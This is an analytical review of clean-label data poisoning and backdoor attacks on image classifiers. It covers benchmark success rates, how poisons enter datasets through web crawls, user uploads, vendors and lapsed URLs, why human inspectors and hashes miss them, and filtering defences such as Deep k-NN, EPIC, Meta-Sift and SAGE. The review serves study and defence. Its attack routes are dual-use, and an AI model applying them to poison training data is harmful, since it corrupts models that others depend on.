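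The black-box scores on CIFAR-10 run from 6.5% to 9.5%, with standard errors of about two points, so they don't support any ranking. Part of each score may come from errors the networks would make without poisoning. Clean versions of the two victim networks misclassify about 23% of test images on average. If the target is chosen at random, and the adversarial label is chosen at random from the nine wrong ones, a clean network would give that label about 2.5% of the time.

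A stronger attacker could succeed much more often in the black-box test. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 poisons (10% of the training set) and let the attacker make them with several networks, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time on unfamiliar networks. With the same budget but only one network, it succeeded 17% of the time. The black-box column shows results for an attacker with few poisons and a single network to make them with.

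Only gradient matching clearly works on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch. The other attacks have success rates between 0.7% and 2.7%, while clean networks with error rates of 5–7% would produce a rate of about 0.6–0.7% without any poisoning. Gradient matching averages 26%, but its success rate varies widely by network, with 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark and succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The 11-point difference on MobileNetV2 is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. When they made the poisons with two networks of each design, success on VGG11 went up to 35%, a rise of almost five standard errors, and the average over the three designs reached 40.7%. The low VGG11 score was therefore mostly a result of making the poisons with ResNet-18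 alone.

On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in eight (32%), a gap that chance could easily produce. But chance can't explain why, with models trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope does so much better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where it scored 2.3%. The clean model's mistakes don't explain it either, since random mistakes among the 199 wrong labels would land on the attacker's label in only 0.2% of trials.

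Controlling half of one class on Tiny ImageNet must help the attacker, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 34–75% of the time on small groups of images there when Xu and colleagues limited it to a tenth of a class. The network design doesn't seem to be the main reason for this success, because on CIFAR-10 the attack almost always failed against VGG13 unless clean networks already did poorly on the target. The weakness of the Tiny ImageNet classifier is a plausible cause, since a network that gets two images in five wrong probably has many test images close to a boundary.

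Both backdoors had low success rates, but they had to hide a 5×5 patch within 8/255 of the original colours. Later attacks such as Checkerboard spread a faint trigger over the whole image and succeed far more often with fewer poisons, so the benchmark's backdoor scores understate what such attacks can do now.

### Figures that disagree

The benchmark paper contains several inconsistencies. The largest is in transfer learning on CIFAR-10, where the success rates in the main results differ from those in the appendix's complete results for every attack except Bullseye Polytope.

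| Attack | White-box, main text | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main text | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 24 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Hidden trigger | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

The two sets may come from different runs. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but all eight go in the same direction, so the runs probably differed in some other way too. The main conclusion still holds, because Bullseye Polytope leads by more than 50 points in both sets.

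Some smaller errors affect single figures:

- The main text puts Convex Polytope's success with SGD and augmentation at 19.09%, while the appendix has 12%. No whole number of successes in 100 trials gives 19.09%, although 21 in 110 would.
- The hidden trigger's average from scratch on CIFAR-10 appears as 2.67%, but its scores on the three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%.
- A note on the 8/255 test describes the hidden trigger's result as unchanged, because its original setup supposedly used that bound. The setup described elsewhere in the paper used 16/255, and the measured rate fell from 69% to 59%.
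- In the main text, feature collision's black-box score on Tiny ImageNet is 2%, as in the appendix. On the Schwarzschild and colleagues results page it is 32%, probably a typing error.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that the gains from a larger poison budget are almost always small, but feature collision is a big exception. Its white-box success rate rose from 22% with 25 poisons (1%) to 59% with 100 (4%) and 93% with 250 (10%). The attack's modest score in the benchmark is mostly due to the benchmark's small poison budget.

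### Measurements since the benchmark

Researchers have measured gradient matching on CIFAR-10 repeatedly since 2021, with differing results. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) reports 35 successes in 100 tests with 1.1% of the training images (about 550) poisoned. This rate is ten percentage points below the benchmark's ResNet-18 score, but the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. A 2023 study by He and colleagues found a similar rate of 35.4% with 500 poisons (1%) and a perturbation bound of 8/255.

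Han and colleagues found a much higher rate in 2026. They ran 20 trials per setting to test a defence. The table shows their success rates, in percent, without any defence.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, 500 poisons (1%) | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, transfer learning | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75 | 95 | 100 |

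At 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on ResNet-18, compared with 45 of 100 in the benchmark. The 30-point gap has a standard error of 10.9 points, so it is 2.8 standard errors wide. A more cautious calculation assumes that both studies had the same true rate, estimated at 50% (60 of 120 trials). The standard error is then 12.2 points, and the gap is 2.5 standard errors wide. Under that assumption, chance would produce a gap at least that large a little more than once in 100 comparisons.

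A difference in method is a more likely explanation than a lucky draw of easy targets, which the standard error already allows for when each trial uses a new random target. Both studies trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with the same poison budget and perturbation bound, so those conditions can't be the reason. The attackers may have made their poisons differently, for example with more restarts or a better-trained substitute network.

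Short training probably contributed to the 78.9% success rate that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 airplanes. Airplanes were among the harder targets in their larger experiment, so the choice of class can't explain the high rate. But attacks can also reach high rates without short training. At 16/255, Han and colleagues' attacks succeeded 95% of the time after 200 epochs, and He and colleagues' succeeded 72.9% of the time after 160.

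Bullseye Polytope's perfect score at 8/255 is less surprising, because an attack with the benchmark's 85% success rate would succeed in all 20 trials about 4% of the time. Han and colleagues' transfer-learning victims also had higher clean accuracy, about 94.6% against the benchmark's 80.4%, so their feature extractor had probably already learned from CIFAR-10. Poisons made up 1% of the data in both tests, but Han and colleagues used 500 and the benchmark used 25. Feature collision's 15% is consistent with either of the benchmark's figures.

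The effect of the perturbation bound is hard to judge from 20 trials. Gradient matching rose from 75% to 95%, a difference of four successes, or 1.8 standard errors, and Bullseye Polytope fell from 100% to 95%, a difference of one. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in six of Han and colleagues' 20 trials (30%), which is consistent with the benchmark's 44%.

Papers also differ in which test images they count. Most backdoor papers leave out images that already belong to the adversarial label's class, but Esfandiari and colleagues include them when measuring the success of a patch backdoor. An unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network therefore scores 10% on their measure.

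### Vision transformers

The networks in the benchmark are all convolutional, so their early layers combine small groups of neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can compare distant patches from the first layer. Recent measurements on transformers mostly concern backdoors, so they don't update the benchmark's single-target scores.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method of choosing hard-to-recognise base images against a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with those for ResNet-18. Each cell gives two success rates in percent, first for random base images and then for chosen ones.

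| Trigger | ResNet-18, 250 poisons (0.5%) | Vision transformer, 500 poisons (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 30.8 / 90.0 | 11.3 / 47.2 |
| Second picture blended in | 28.9 / 47.7 | 23.1 / 38.6 |
| Wave pattern | 50.3 / 81.7 | 35.6 / 45.0 |

The transformer was harder to poison in every case, even with twice as many poisons. Pretraining may explain this better than its design does. The transformer classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, far more than a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which suggests that it was pretrained on a larger dataset. A network that already recognises birds very well is less likely to learn to rely on a patch.

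Attacks designed for transformers can succeed more often. *Megatron* (2024) describes a clean-label backdoor that succeeded at least 95% of the time on four datasets when the source class could be any class other than the adversarial label. In separate tests with one specific source class, it succeeded more often than the two earlier hidden-trigger attacks tested. One of these reached 78–87%, and the other, which warps the image slightly, reached only 5–20%.

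## How poisoned images enter a dataset and pass inspection

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves, but a real attacker has to get somebody else to do it. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular dog as a frog and has prepared some subtly altered photographs of frogs. The photographs have to reach a curator, be labeled "frog" and pass any checks before training.

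### Routes into a dataset

An attacker could post poisoned images on the web, where, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, a data-collecting program may pick them up. CIFAR-10 was drawn from a larger collection of images gathered through search engines, so an altered picture of a frog that ranked among the first few thousand results for "frog" could have ended up in that larger collection.

User uploads are a more direct route, since an attacker may need only an account to submit poisoned images. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, many practitioners build datasets from the files, emails and profiles that pass through their own systems, and do nothing to keep malicious contributors out.

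A data supplier has the most control. Zeng and colleagues note that companies increasingly train on data from vendors, marketplaces and crowdsourcing platforms. A dishonest vendor could alter hundreds of images of one class in a single delivery. Even an honest vendor could pass on poisoned images it had collected from the web.

On all three routes, someone other than the attacker often assigns the label. This hinders the insertion attack but not a clean-label attack, because a careful labeller will give the altered frogs the label the attack requires. A clean-label attacker therefore needs no access to the labelling process, and better labelling doesn't protect the curator.

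*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as a realistic threat model. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus programs assign the labels.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker alters the final 32×32 image. An attacker who posts a full-size photograph on the web has to expect the curator's software to shrink it and perhaps compress it again, which could blur a pattern worked out pixel by pixel. An attacker who knew the exact processing could allow for it, but an outsider would often have to guess. Published success rates may therefore be too high for attacks through the web.

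### How much of a dataset an outsider can control

Publishers of many large image datasets release only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses later change hands, and the new owner can replace the picture that the caption describes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an outsider could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images, for about $60.

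That percentage sounds negligible, but LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures. In CIFAR-10 it would be five.

The outsider can't edit the captions but can choose which ones to target. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave the target image the adversarial label in 60% of cases. The replacement images didn't have to look harmless, because nobody inspects a dataset of that size image by image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outsiders can get images into a dataset, but it provides little evidence about whether those images would pass a review.

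People also still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues took over a few lapsed addresses from each of ten datasets, counted the requests, and answered each with an error message. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their definition was strict and probably missed some.

CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are not exposed in this way because people normally download them as finished archives that include the images. The danger is to someone who compiles a new dataset of the same kind.

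A count by Schwarzschild and colleagues is more reassuring for such a curator. They searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten class names and recorded the source of each of the first 100 results. No source supplied more than 14 of them.

| Search term | Results from the largest source | Results from the five largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 7 | 23 |
| Automobile | 9 | 31 |
| Bird | 7 | 24 |
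| Cat | 8 | 29 |
| Deer | 6 | 25 |
| Dog | 14 | 36 |
| Frog | 5 | 20 |
| Horse | 9 | 24 |
| Ship | 9 | 29 |
| Truck | 9 | 30 |

In the benchmark, the attacker can poison 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. Only the largest source of dog pictures supplied more than that share of the dog class. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore call 25 poisons among 250 images of a class a large budget in realistic settings.

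The count doesn't rule out an attack, though. If the same shares held for all 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, the largest source would supply 250 of the frogs and 700 of the dogs. Some attacks need far fewer images. Checkerboard usually succeeded with 20 poisons (0.04% of the training set), and gradient matching often succeeded with 50 (0.1%) on easy target images.

It is also unclear how well a site's share measures what one attacker can do. A large photo site may have thousands of contributors, each with only a few pictures in the results, but one attacker can open accounts on several sites. The count covers only the first 100 results for ten common words. A curator who needs thousands of pictures has to go much further down the list, and a rarer class may have fewer sources.

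### What the usual checks detect

An altered photo of a frog passes label review because it still matches its label, and a second or third reviewer will most likely agree with the first. Some curators also reject unclear images, as CIFAR-10's did, but an attacker can avoid this by starting with a clear photo.

**Duplicate removal.** Software usually finds exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single colour value changes the hash, so a poison doesn't match even its own base image. Near-duplicate detectors allow small differences and might well match the two, but only if the dataset contains both. An attacker can avoid this by starting from an unpublished photograph. Even if the detector finds the pair, the comparison doesn't show which image is clean, so the software may keep the poison.

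A near-duplicate search could also catch several poisons made from one base image. But some attacks need different base images anyway, as Shafahi and colleagues found when they retrained all the network's layers.

Comparing the training set with the test set stops the insertion attack if the target image is in the test set, because the same picture then appears in both. Shafahi and colleagues removed such duplicates from their data because a picture in both sets could serve as both base image and target, which would make the attack trivial. A typical clean-label poison for the dog image looks like a frog, so this comparison wouldn't find it.

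Accuracy on held-out images is a poor test for poisoning. A targeted attack adds at most one mistake to the test results, too few to notice, and ordinary test images lack the trigger that would reveal a backdoor.

Sometimes the curator collects all the images before setting some aside for testing. A few poisoned images may end up in the test set, but they won't reveal the attack. The network will probably classify an altered frog as a frog, which counts as correct.

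NIST says that accuracy monitoring usually exposes attacks on overall accuracy, but calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It also describes a stricter test, developed for spam filters, that rejects a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues argue that such tests fail against their attack because the poisons barely affect accuracy on other images.

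### Testing professional inspectors

The best evidence on human review comes from Zeng and colleagues, who recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one set per attack, with 100 poisoned images in each. Three people inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one. The inspectors saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

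| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Number of inspectors | Share of poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 3 | 8.33% |
| Labels and pixels | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Pixels only | 5 | 15 | Over 86% |

The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when only the labels had changed, but did little better than chance when only the pixels had changed. Someone who flags 10% of the images at random will catch about 10% of the poisoned ones. The inspectors also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

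At these rates, the review would remove few of the poisons from a pixel-only set. Suppose a curator deletes everything that one inspector flags, and the inspector flags 9.13% of clean images in every set. In a pixel-only set of 900 clean images and 100 poisons, the curator would delete about 82 clean images and 14 poisons, reducing the poisons' share from 10% to 9.5%. In the label-only set, the same procedure would reduce it to about 1%.

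If applied to all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons (1%), the procedure would discard about 4,500 clean images and leave about 430 of the poisons. That probably wouldn't stop gradient matching, which worked about as well on dogs with 375 poisons (0.75%) as with 500.

Letting three inspectors vote wouldn't solve the problem, because voting removes random mistakes, and here most inspectors make the same mistake of passing the poisoned image. If each independently flags 14% of the poisons, a majority will flag only about 5%.

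Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 in their study and acknowledge that resolution might matter. At 32×32 pixels, even an unaltered photograph looks blocky, which could hide a faint pattern. Larger images give an inspector more to examine but also give an attacker more pixels to alter.

The question also combined two judgements, so an inspector who saw an obvious frog labelled "frog" may have approved it without looking for strange textures. People who had seen examples of poisons beforehand might have done better. But these inspectors were at least looking for manipulated images, while an ordinary labeller is only asked what the picture shows.

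The choice of attacks also limits the conclusion. All five pixel-only attacks were clean-label backdoors: the label-consistent attack, the hidden-trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus. None targeted a single image, so the study didn't test poisons made by gradient matching or Bullseye Polytope. One version of Narcissus changed colour values by up to 16/255, twice the benchmark's limit, so there is little reason to expect people to spot the fainter changes at 8/255.

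The high share of poisons probably made the task easier than a real review. With 100 poisons in 1,000 pictures, an inspector had many chances to notice a repeated pattern. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the inspector would see about one poison in 1,000 pictures.

Closer inspection might catch more poisoned images, but it takes longer. Han and colleagues argue that rapid visual screening can't verify images against clean-label attacks and that the work of careful checking grows in proportion to the number of images. Checking CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at one minute each would take about 833 hours. Automated methods, including the one that Zeng and colleagues developed after this study, are meant to avoid that work.

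### Poisons that look wrong

Schwarzschild and colleagues object that some attacks described as clean-label visibly distort images. When they recreated the original attacks, feature collision made an image of a cat unrecognisable, and Convex Polytope covered one of an airplane in noise.

If nobody can tell that the picture shows a cat, a labeller has no reason to label it "cat", so the poison doesn't meet the definition of a clean label. But the noisy airplane image still shows an airplane, so it would pass a check of the label alone. A curator would have to reject it for poor image quality.

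The objection applies mainly to the early attacks, which allowed larger changes. The benchmark's limit of 8/255 excludes the worst distortions, and several attacks still succeed under it.

A distortion that is obvious in a research paper may be hard to notice in practice. Papers often print the poisoned image next to its base image, which makes the changes easy to see. A reviewer sees only the poisoned image, and web pictures often contain noise from poor cameras or heavy compression. If nobody looks at the pictures, distortion doesn't matter. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that evading automated detection may be more important than looking natural in many settings.

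### What file hashes can prevent

Hashes let users detect changes made to pictures after the curator has finished the dataset. The curator computes a cryptographic hash of every picture, for example with SHA-256, and publishes the hashes with the list of image URLs. Users hash each picture they download and discard any whose hash doesn't match the published one.

This blocks the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied. After they contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the team added an option to check them to the most popular download program. Hashes help only if downloaders check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset checked them.

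The check also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have kept a third of the dataset.

Perceptual hashes are meant to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, so a clean-label poison, which is a slightly changed picture, may pass without extra effort. An attacker can also deliberately adjust an image to get past the hash check, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

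A hash check cannot detect images that were poisoned before the hash was computed. If a curator collects an altered image of a frog, they will compute the hash from the altered version, and users' copies of the poisoned image will pass the check.

### What provenance records can prevent

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who supplied it and who has changed it since. You can't tell from the record whether the pixels have been poisoned, but it makes two other defences possible.

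Dataset curators can limit how many images any single source may contribute to a class. A limit of 1% would allow 50 images in a CIFAR-10 class. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with dog images, cutting the number of poisoned images from 500 (1% of the training set) to 50 (0.1%) weakened the gradient matching attack but did not stop it. An attacker with several accounts could also get around the limit.

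The record also helps after an attack is discovered. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a wrong prediction back to the training examples that caused it. If several of those examples came from one account, the curator can remove everything that account supplied and retrain the model. But someone first has to notice the wrong prediction, which may occur on only one image.

### Official guidance

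In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners published advice on protecting training data, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The co-authors include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the intended readers are defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure and national security systems, but much of the advice applies to any curator:

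- Keep a signed record of every change to the data, in a form that allows additions but no silent edits.
- Publish hashes of the raw files, and have users check them when they download.
- Download the listed files again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed.
- Certify, as far as possible, that the dataset contained no malicious material when it was published.

The NSA also recommends content credentials, which are signed notes inside a media file about its origin and edits. The agency cautions that they don't establish whether the content is true. An attacker could sign an altered photograph under a real name, and the credentials would still be accurate.

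General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original version to hash. NSA suggests using a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. This could work against clean-label poisons if the copies must match exactly, but the curator would then lose most pictures that websites have resized. If near-matches count, an altered copy of a popular photograph might pass because the original is on many websites. NSA advises organisations that can't check their data properly to avoid web crawls for now.

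Some of the other advice is better suited to cruder attacks. NSA suggests adding clean or augmented images to outnumber the poisons, but an attacker who uses gradient matching can plan for augmentation. NSA also says that an abrupt, dramatic change in a model's behaviour is more likely to mean an attack, while a gradual one suggests drift in the input data, but a targeted attack causes neither kind of change.

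NSA warns that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model, and it calls filtering malicious data a "best-effort endeavor". For targeted attacks, NIST recommends access controls, data cleaning and records of provenance and integrity, but says only that they mitigate some of the risk.

### Documented cases

NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, none of which involved an image classifier:

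- In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their later messages through.
- On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify it.

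The VirusTotal case is the closest to a clean-label attack, because the attackers supplied files to a system that other people ran. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers could target a model already in use. By contrast, someone who poisons a fixed image dataset must act before training and may never learn who used the data.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited the weakness they found. They searched two datasets for addresses that had changed owner and now returned different pictures. They found one such address in Conceptual Captions, and it showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the addresses whose pictures had changed and found nothing malicious.

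NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The lack of known cases fits that view, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful targeted attack produces one wrong answer from an otherwise normal model, and whoever notices it will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

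## What filters and provable methods achieve

Human reviewers miss most clean-label poisons, so removing them requires software. Filters search the training set for suspicious images and delete them. Provable methods leave the images in but train the classifier so that a small number of poisons, of any kind, cannot change certain predictions.

### Deep k-NN: comparing an image's label with its neighbours

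A poison made by feature collision has the features of one class and the label of another. Deep k-NN looks for this mismatch. For each training image, it finds the k images with the most similar features, and it deletes the training image if its label is not the most common one among them.

The number k has to be large enough that clean images outnumber poisons among a poison's neighbours. Suppose five poisons labelled "ship" lie among the frogs. With k = 3, all of a poison's neighbours may be other poisons, in which case the filter keeps it. With k = 11, at most four neighbours are poisons and the other seven are probably clean frogs, so the filter deletes it. A defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) recommends setting k to between one and two times the number of images per class.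 When k was more than four times that number, the filter deleted so many clean images that accuracy fell sharply.

In CIFAR-10 tests, Deep k-NN detected 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons. It also deleted 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images, respectively, and no attack succeeded after filtering. A simpler rule, which deletes the images farthest from their class average, detected 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the feature-collision ones.

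The tests favoured the filter because the defender had a feature extractor trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which someone compiling a new dataset from untrusted sources may not have. The filter also became less reliable when the target image's class was much smaller than the others, since a poisoned image then had too few clean neighbours. Duplicating the images in the small class until all classes were the same size solved this problem.

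Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may fail against poisons that don't cluster around the target. Gradient matching produces such poisons, because it doesn't require them to have the target's features. When Han and colleagues tested the filter in 2026 on datasets with 500 gradient-matching poisons (1% of CIFAR-10), it found an average of 19 at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and 56 at 22/255. It found only 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons at 8/255, probably because such small changes leave most poisons' features among those of their own class.

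### EPIC: deleting images with isolated gradients

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed. Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch needed about 8% of its 500 poisons, while Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning needed about 90% of its poisons.

Their explanation is that small pixel changes can bring the gradients of only a few base images close to that of the mislabelled target. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their class. Each poison starts from a different base image and its gradient takes a different path, so these gradients also end up far from one another. The gradients of ineffective poisons form larger clusters.

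EPIC, their filter, deletes isolated images while the network trains:

1. The network trains on all the images for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, the program picks representative images, 10–30% of the total, so that every image's gradient is close to that of some representative.
3. It assigns each image to the nearest representative.
4. It deletes any representative to which it has assigned no other image.
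5. Training continues, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

To save time, the program uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, which captures most of the differences between images.

On the benchmark's 100 sets of gradient-matching poisons, EPIC lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 2.3% and the network's accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5% when representatives made up 10% of the data. When they made up 30%, the success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 87.1%. Yang and colleagues also proved that training on the remaining images lowers the loss in much the same way as training on all of them, but this doesn't guarantee that an attack fails.

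### Why a reference set must be pure

Many other defences compare the training data with a reference set of images that the defender believes to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five of these defences with a few poisoned images in the reference set.

| Defence | What it does | Poisons in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Catches 99.95% | Catches 3.11% |
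| MNTD | Recognises networks with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | Scores 99.92 (guessing: 50) | Scores 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor from a network | 30 of 1,000 | Leaves 18.83% attack success | Leaves 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor from a network | 8 of 1,000 | Leaves 12.58% attack success | Leaves 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% accuracy |

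The frequency detector learns what a normal picture looks like from its reference images. With one BadNets poison among 100 reference images, it caught far fewer than the 50% of poisons that random guessing would catch. Zeng and colleagues say that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poisons, but their table supports this only for I-BAU. MW-Net was affected much less, losing about nine percentage points of accuracy when a fifth of its reference images had wrong labels.

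A defender who picks reference images at random will often include a poisoned image. If poisoned images make up 1% of a dataset, a random sample of 100 images contains at least one of them 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost always does.

Ordinary outlier detection doesn't reliably separate poisoned images from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues used five such methods to select the 100 most normal-looking images from a CIFAR-10 class in which 10% of the images carried the Narcissus trigger. The best method picked 94 clean images, where a random choice would average 90, and the worst picked only poisoned images.

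### Meta-Sift: selecting images that predict the rest badly

Zeng and colleagues then designed Meta-Sift to select a clean reference set from a poisoned dataset. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images will do badly on poisons, because they come from a different distribution. The ideal version of the method would divide the training set into a part B and a remainder so as to

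maximise Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i; w*(B)) over the images outside B,

where w*(B) are the weights that training on B alone produces. B must contain most of the data and the same number of images from each class. If poisons are the images that clean data predicts worst, this pushes them into the remainder.

Trying every possible division would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network calculates the weight from the classifier's loss on that image. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns mainly from images with high weights, and the second network learns to give low weights to images on which the classifier has a high loss. After one pass through the data, the program randomly perturbs the images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and recalculates the weights. It repeats the process several times, averages each image's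 weights and selects the images with the highest averages in each class.

Zeng and colleagues used this method to select 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the selection contained no poisons under any of 12 attacks. In a follow-up test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of BadNets poisons with a set selected this way, almost as many as with a perfectly clean set (89.3%). Larger selections are more likely to include poisons. On the German traffic signs, the selection stayed nearly clean up to about 2,000 images (5% of the dataset) when the poisons carried the Narcissus trigger.

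The 12 attacks didn't include gradient matching or Bullseye Polytope. A clean-label poison made by either still looks like its class, so a model trained on clean data may not have a high loss on it. Meta-Sift only has to find some safe images, so it doesn't need to recognise every poison. When Han and colleagues used it in reverse, to delete the 1,000 lowest-scoring images, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisons on average.

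### SAGE: comparing images with verified examples

Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, uses a reference set that deliberately includes poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, it needs 22 images that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

SAGE compares images using a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100. That training resembles the filter's later task, since the extractor learns to predict an image's class from its similarity to a small set of labelled images. To check a new image x, the program calculates

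q(x) = Σ_poisons exp(κ · s(x, v)) / Σ_all exp(κ · s(x, v))

In this formula, v is a verified image and s is the cosine similarity between the features of x and v. The numerator sums over only the verified poisons, and the denominator sums over all 22 images. The constant κ controls how strongly q(x) depends on the most similar images. The program deletes x if q(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose κ is 13, close to one of the values that Han and colleagues report. A picture labelled "frog" has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the two verified poisons, which are also frogs, 0.7 to each of the two clean frogs and 0.2 to each of the other 18 images. Then q is 0.78 and the program deletes the picture. If the 0.8 and the 0.7 are swapped, q is 0.21 and the program keeps it. The 18 images from other classes contribute less than half a percent of the sum in the denominator.

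This also suggests why the clean examples have to cover every class. If they include no deer, a clean deer image may resemble none of them and could score too close to the poisons. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random instead of by class, the filter deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. With examples balanced by class, it deleted about 200 in the same test and 270 to 510 in their main experiments.

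### Success rates and discarded images

A filter could stop almost any attack by deleting most of the dataset, so the number of discarded images matters as much as the success rate. The table shows Han and colleagues' results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1%) and a bound of 16/255. Confusion Training, which they also tested, trains a network on the suspect data and deliberately mislabelled clean images. The wrong labels prevent the network from fitting ordinary images, so any suspect images it still fits are likely to be poisons.

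| Defence | Attack success (%) | Images removed | Poisons among them | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | 0 | 94.9 |
| SAGE | 5 | 897 | 480 | 89.9 |
| EPIC | 5 | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 10 | 225 | 39 | 90.1 |
| Confusion Training | 15 | – | – | 90.5 |
| Meta-Sift in reverse | 40 | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5 |

The attack had the same success rate against SAGE and EPIC, but SAGE deleted 1.8% of the dataset and EPIC deleted 40%. EPIC removed about 41% of the clean images and only 12% of the poisons, so deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more poisons. EPIC could still have weakened the attack if the 60 poisons it removed included most of the effective ones. Yang and colleagues' work suggests that only about 40 of the 500 poisons are effective.

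The defended networks probably trained under different conditions from the undefended ones. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points with Deep k-NN, which can't be explained by the less than half a percent of images it deleted. The different conditions may have weakened the attack too. Attack success fell from 95% to 40% with Meta-Sift in reverse, even though it removed only a tenth of the poisons. Comparing the defences with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the undefended network. The number of poisons that SAGE found is stronger evidence that the filter works, because it doesn't depend on how the networks trained.

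Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so one attack succeeded against SAGE (5%) and two against Deep k-NN (10%), a difference too small to show that either defense is better. SAGE also stopped all 20 Bullseye Polytope attacks at each of three perturbation bounds, but zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%.

On Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues tested only Bullseye Polytope, with 250 poisons (0.25%) at 8/255. SAGE deleted 187 images, of which 126 were poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% (six successes) to 10% (two) with no loss of accuracy. The drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The filter removed about half the poisons, but the test was too small to show how much protection that gives.

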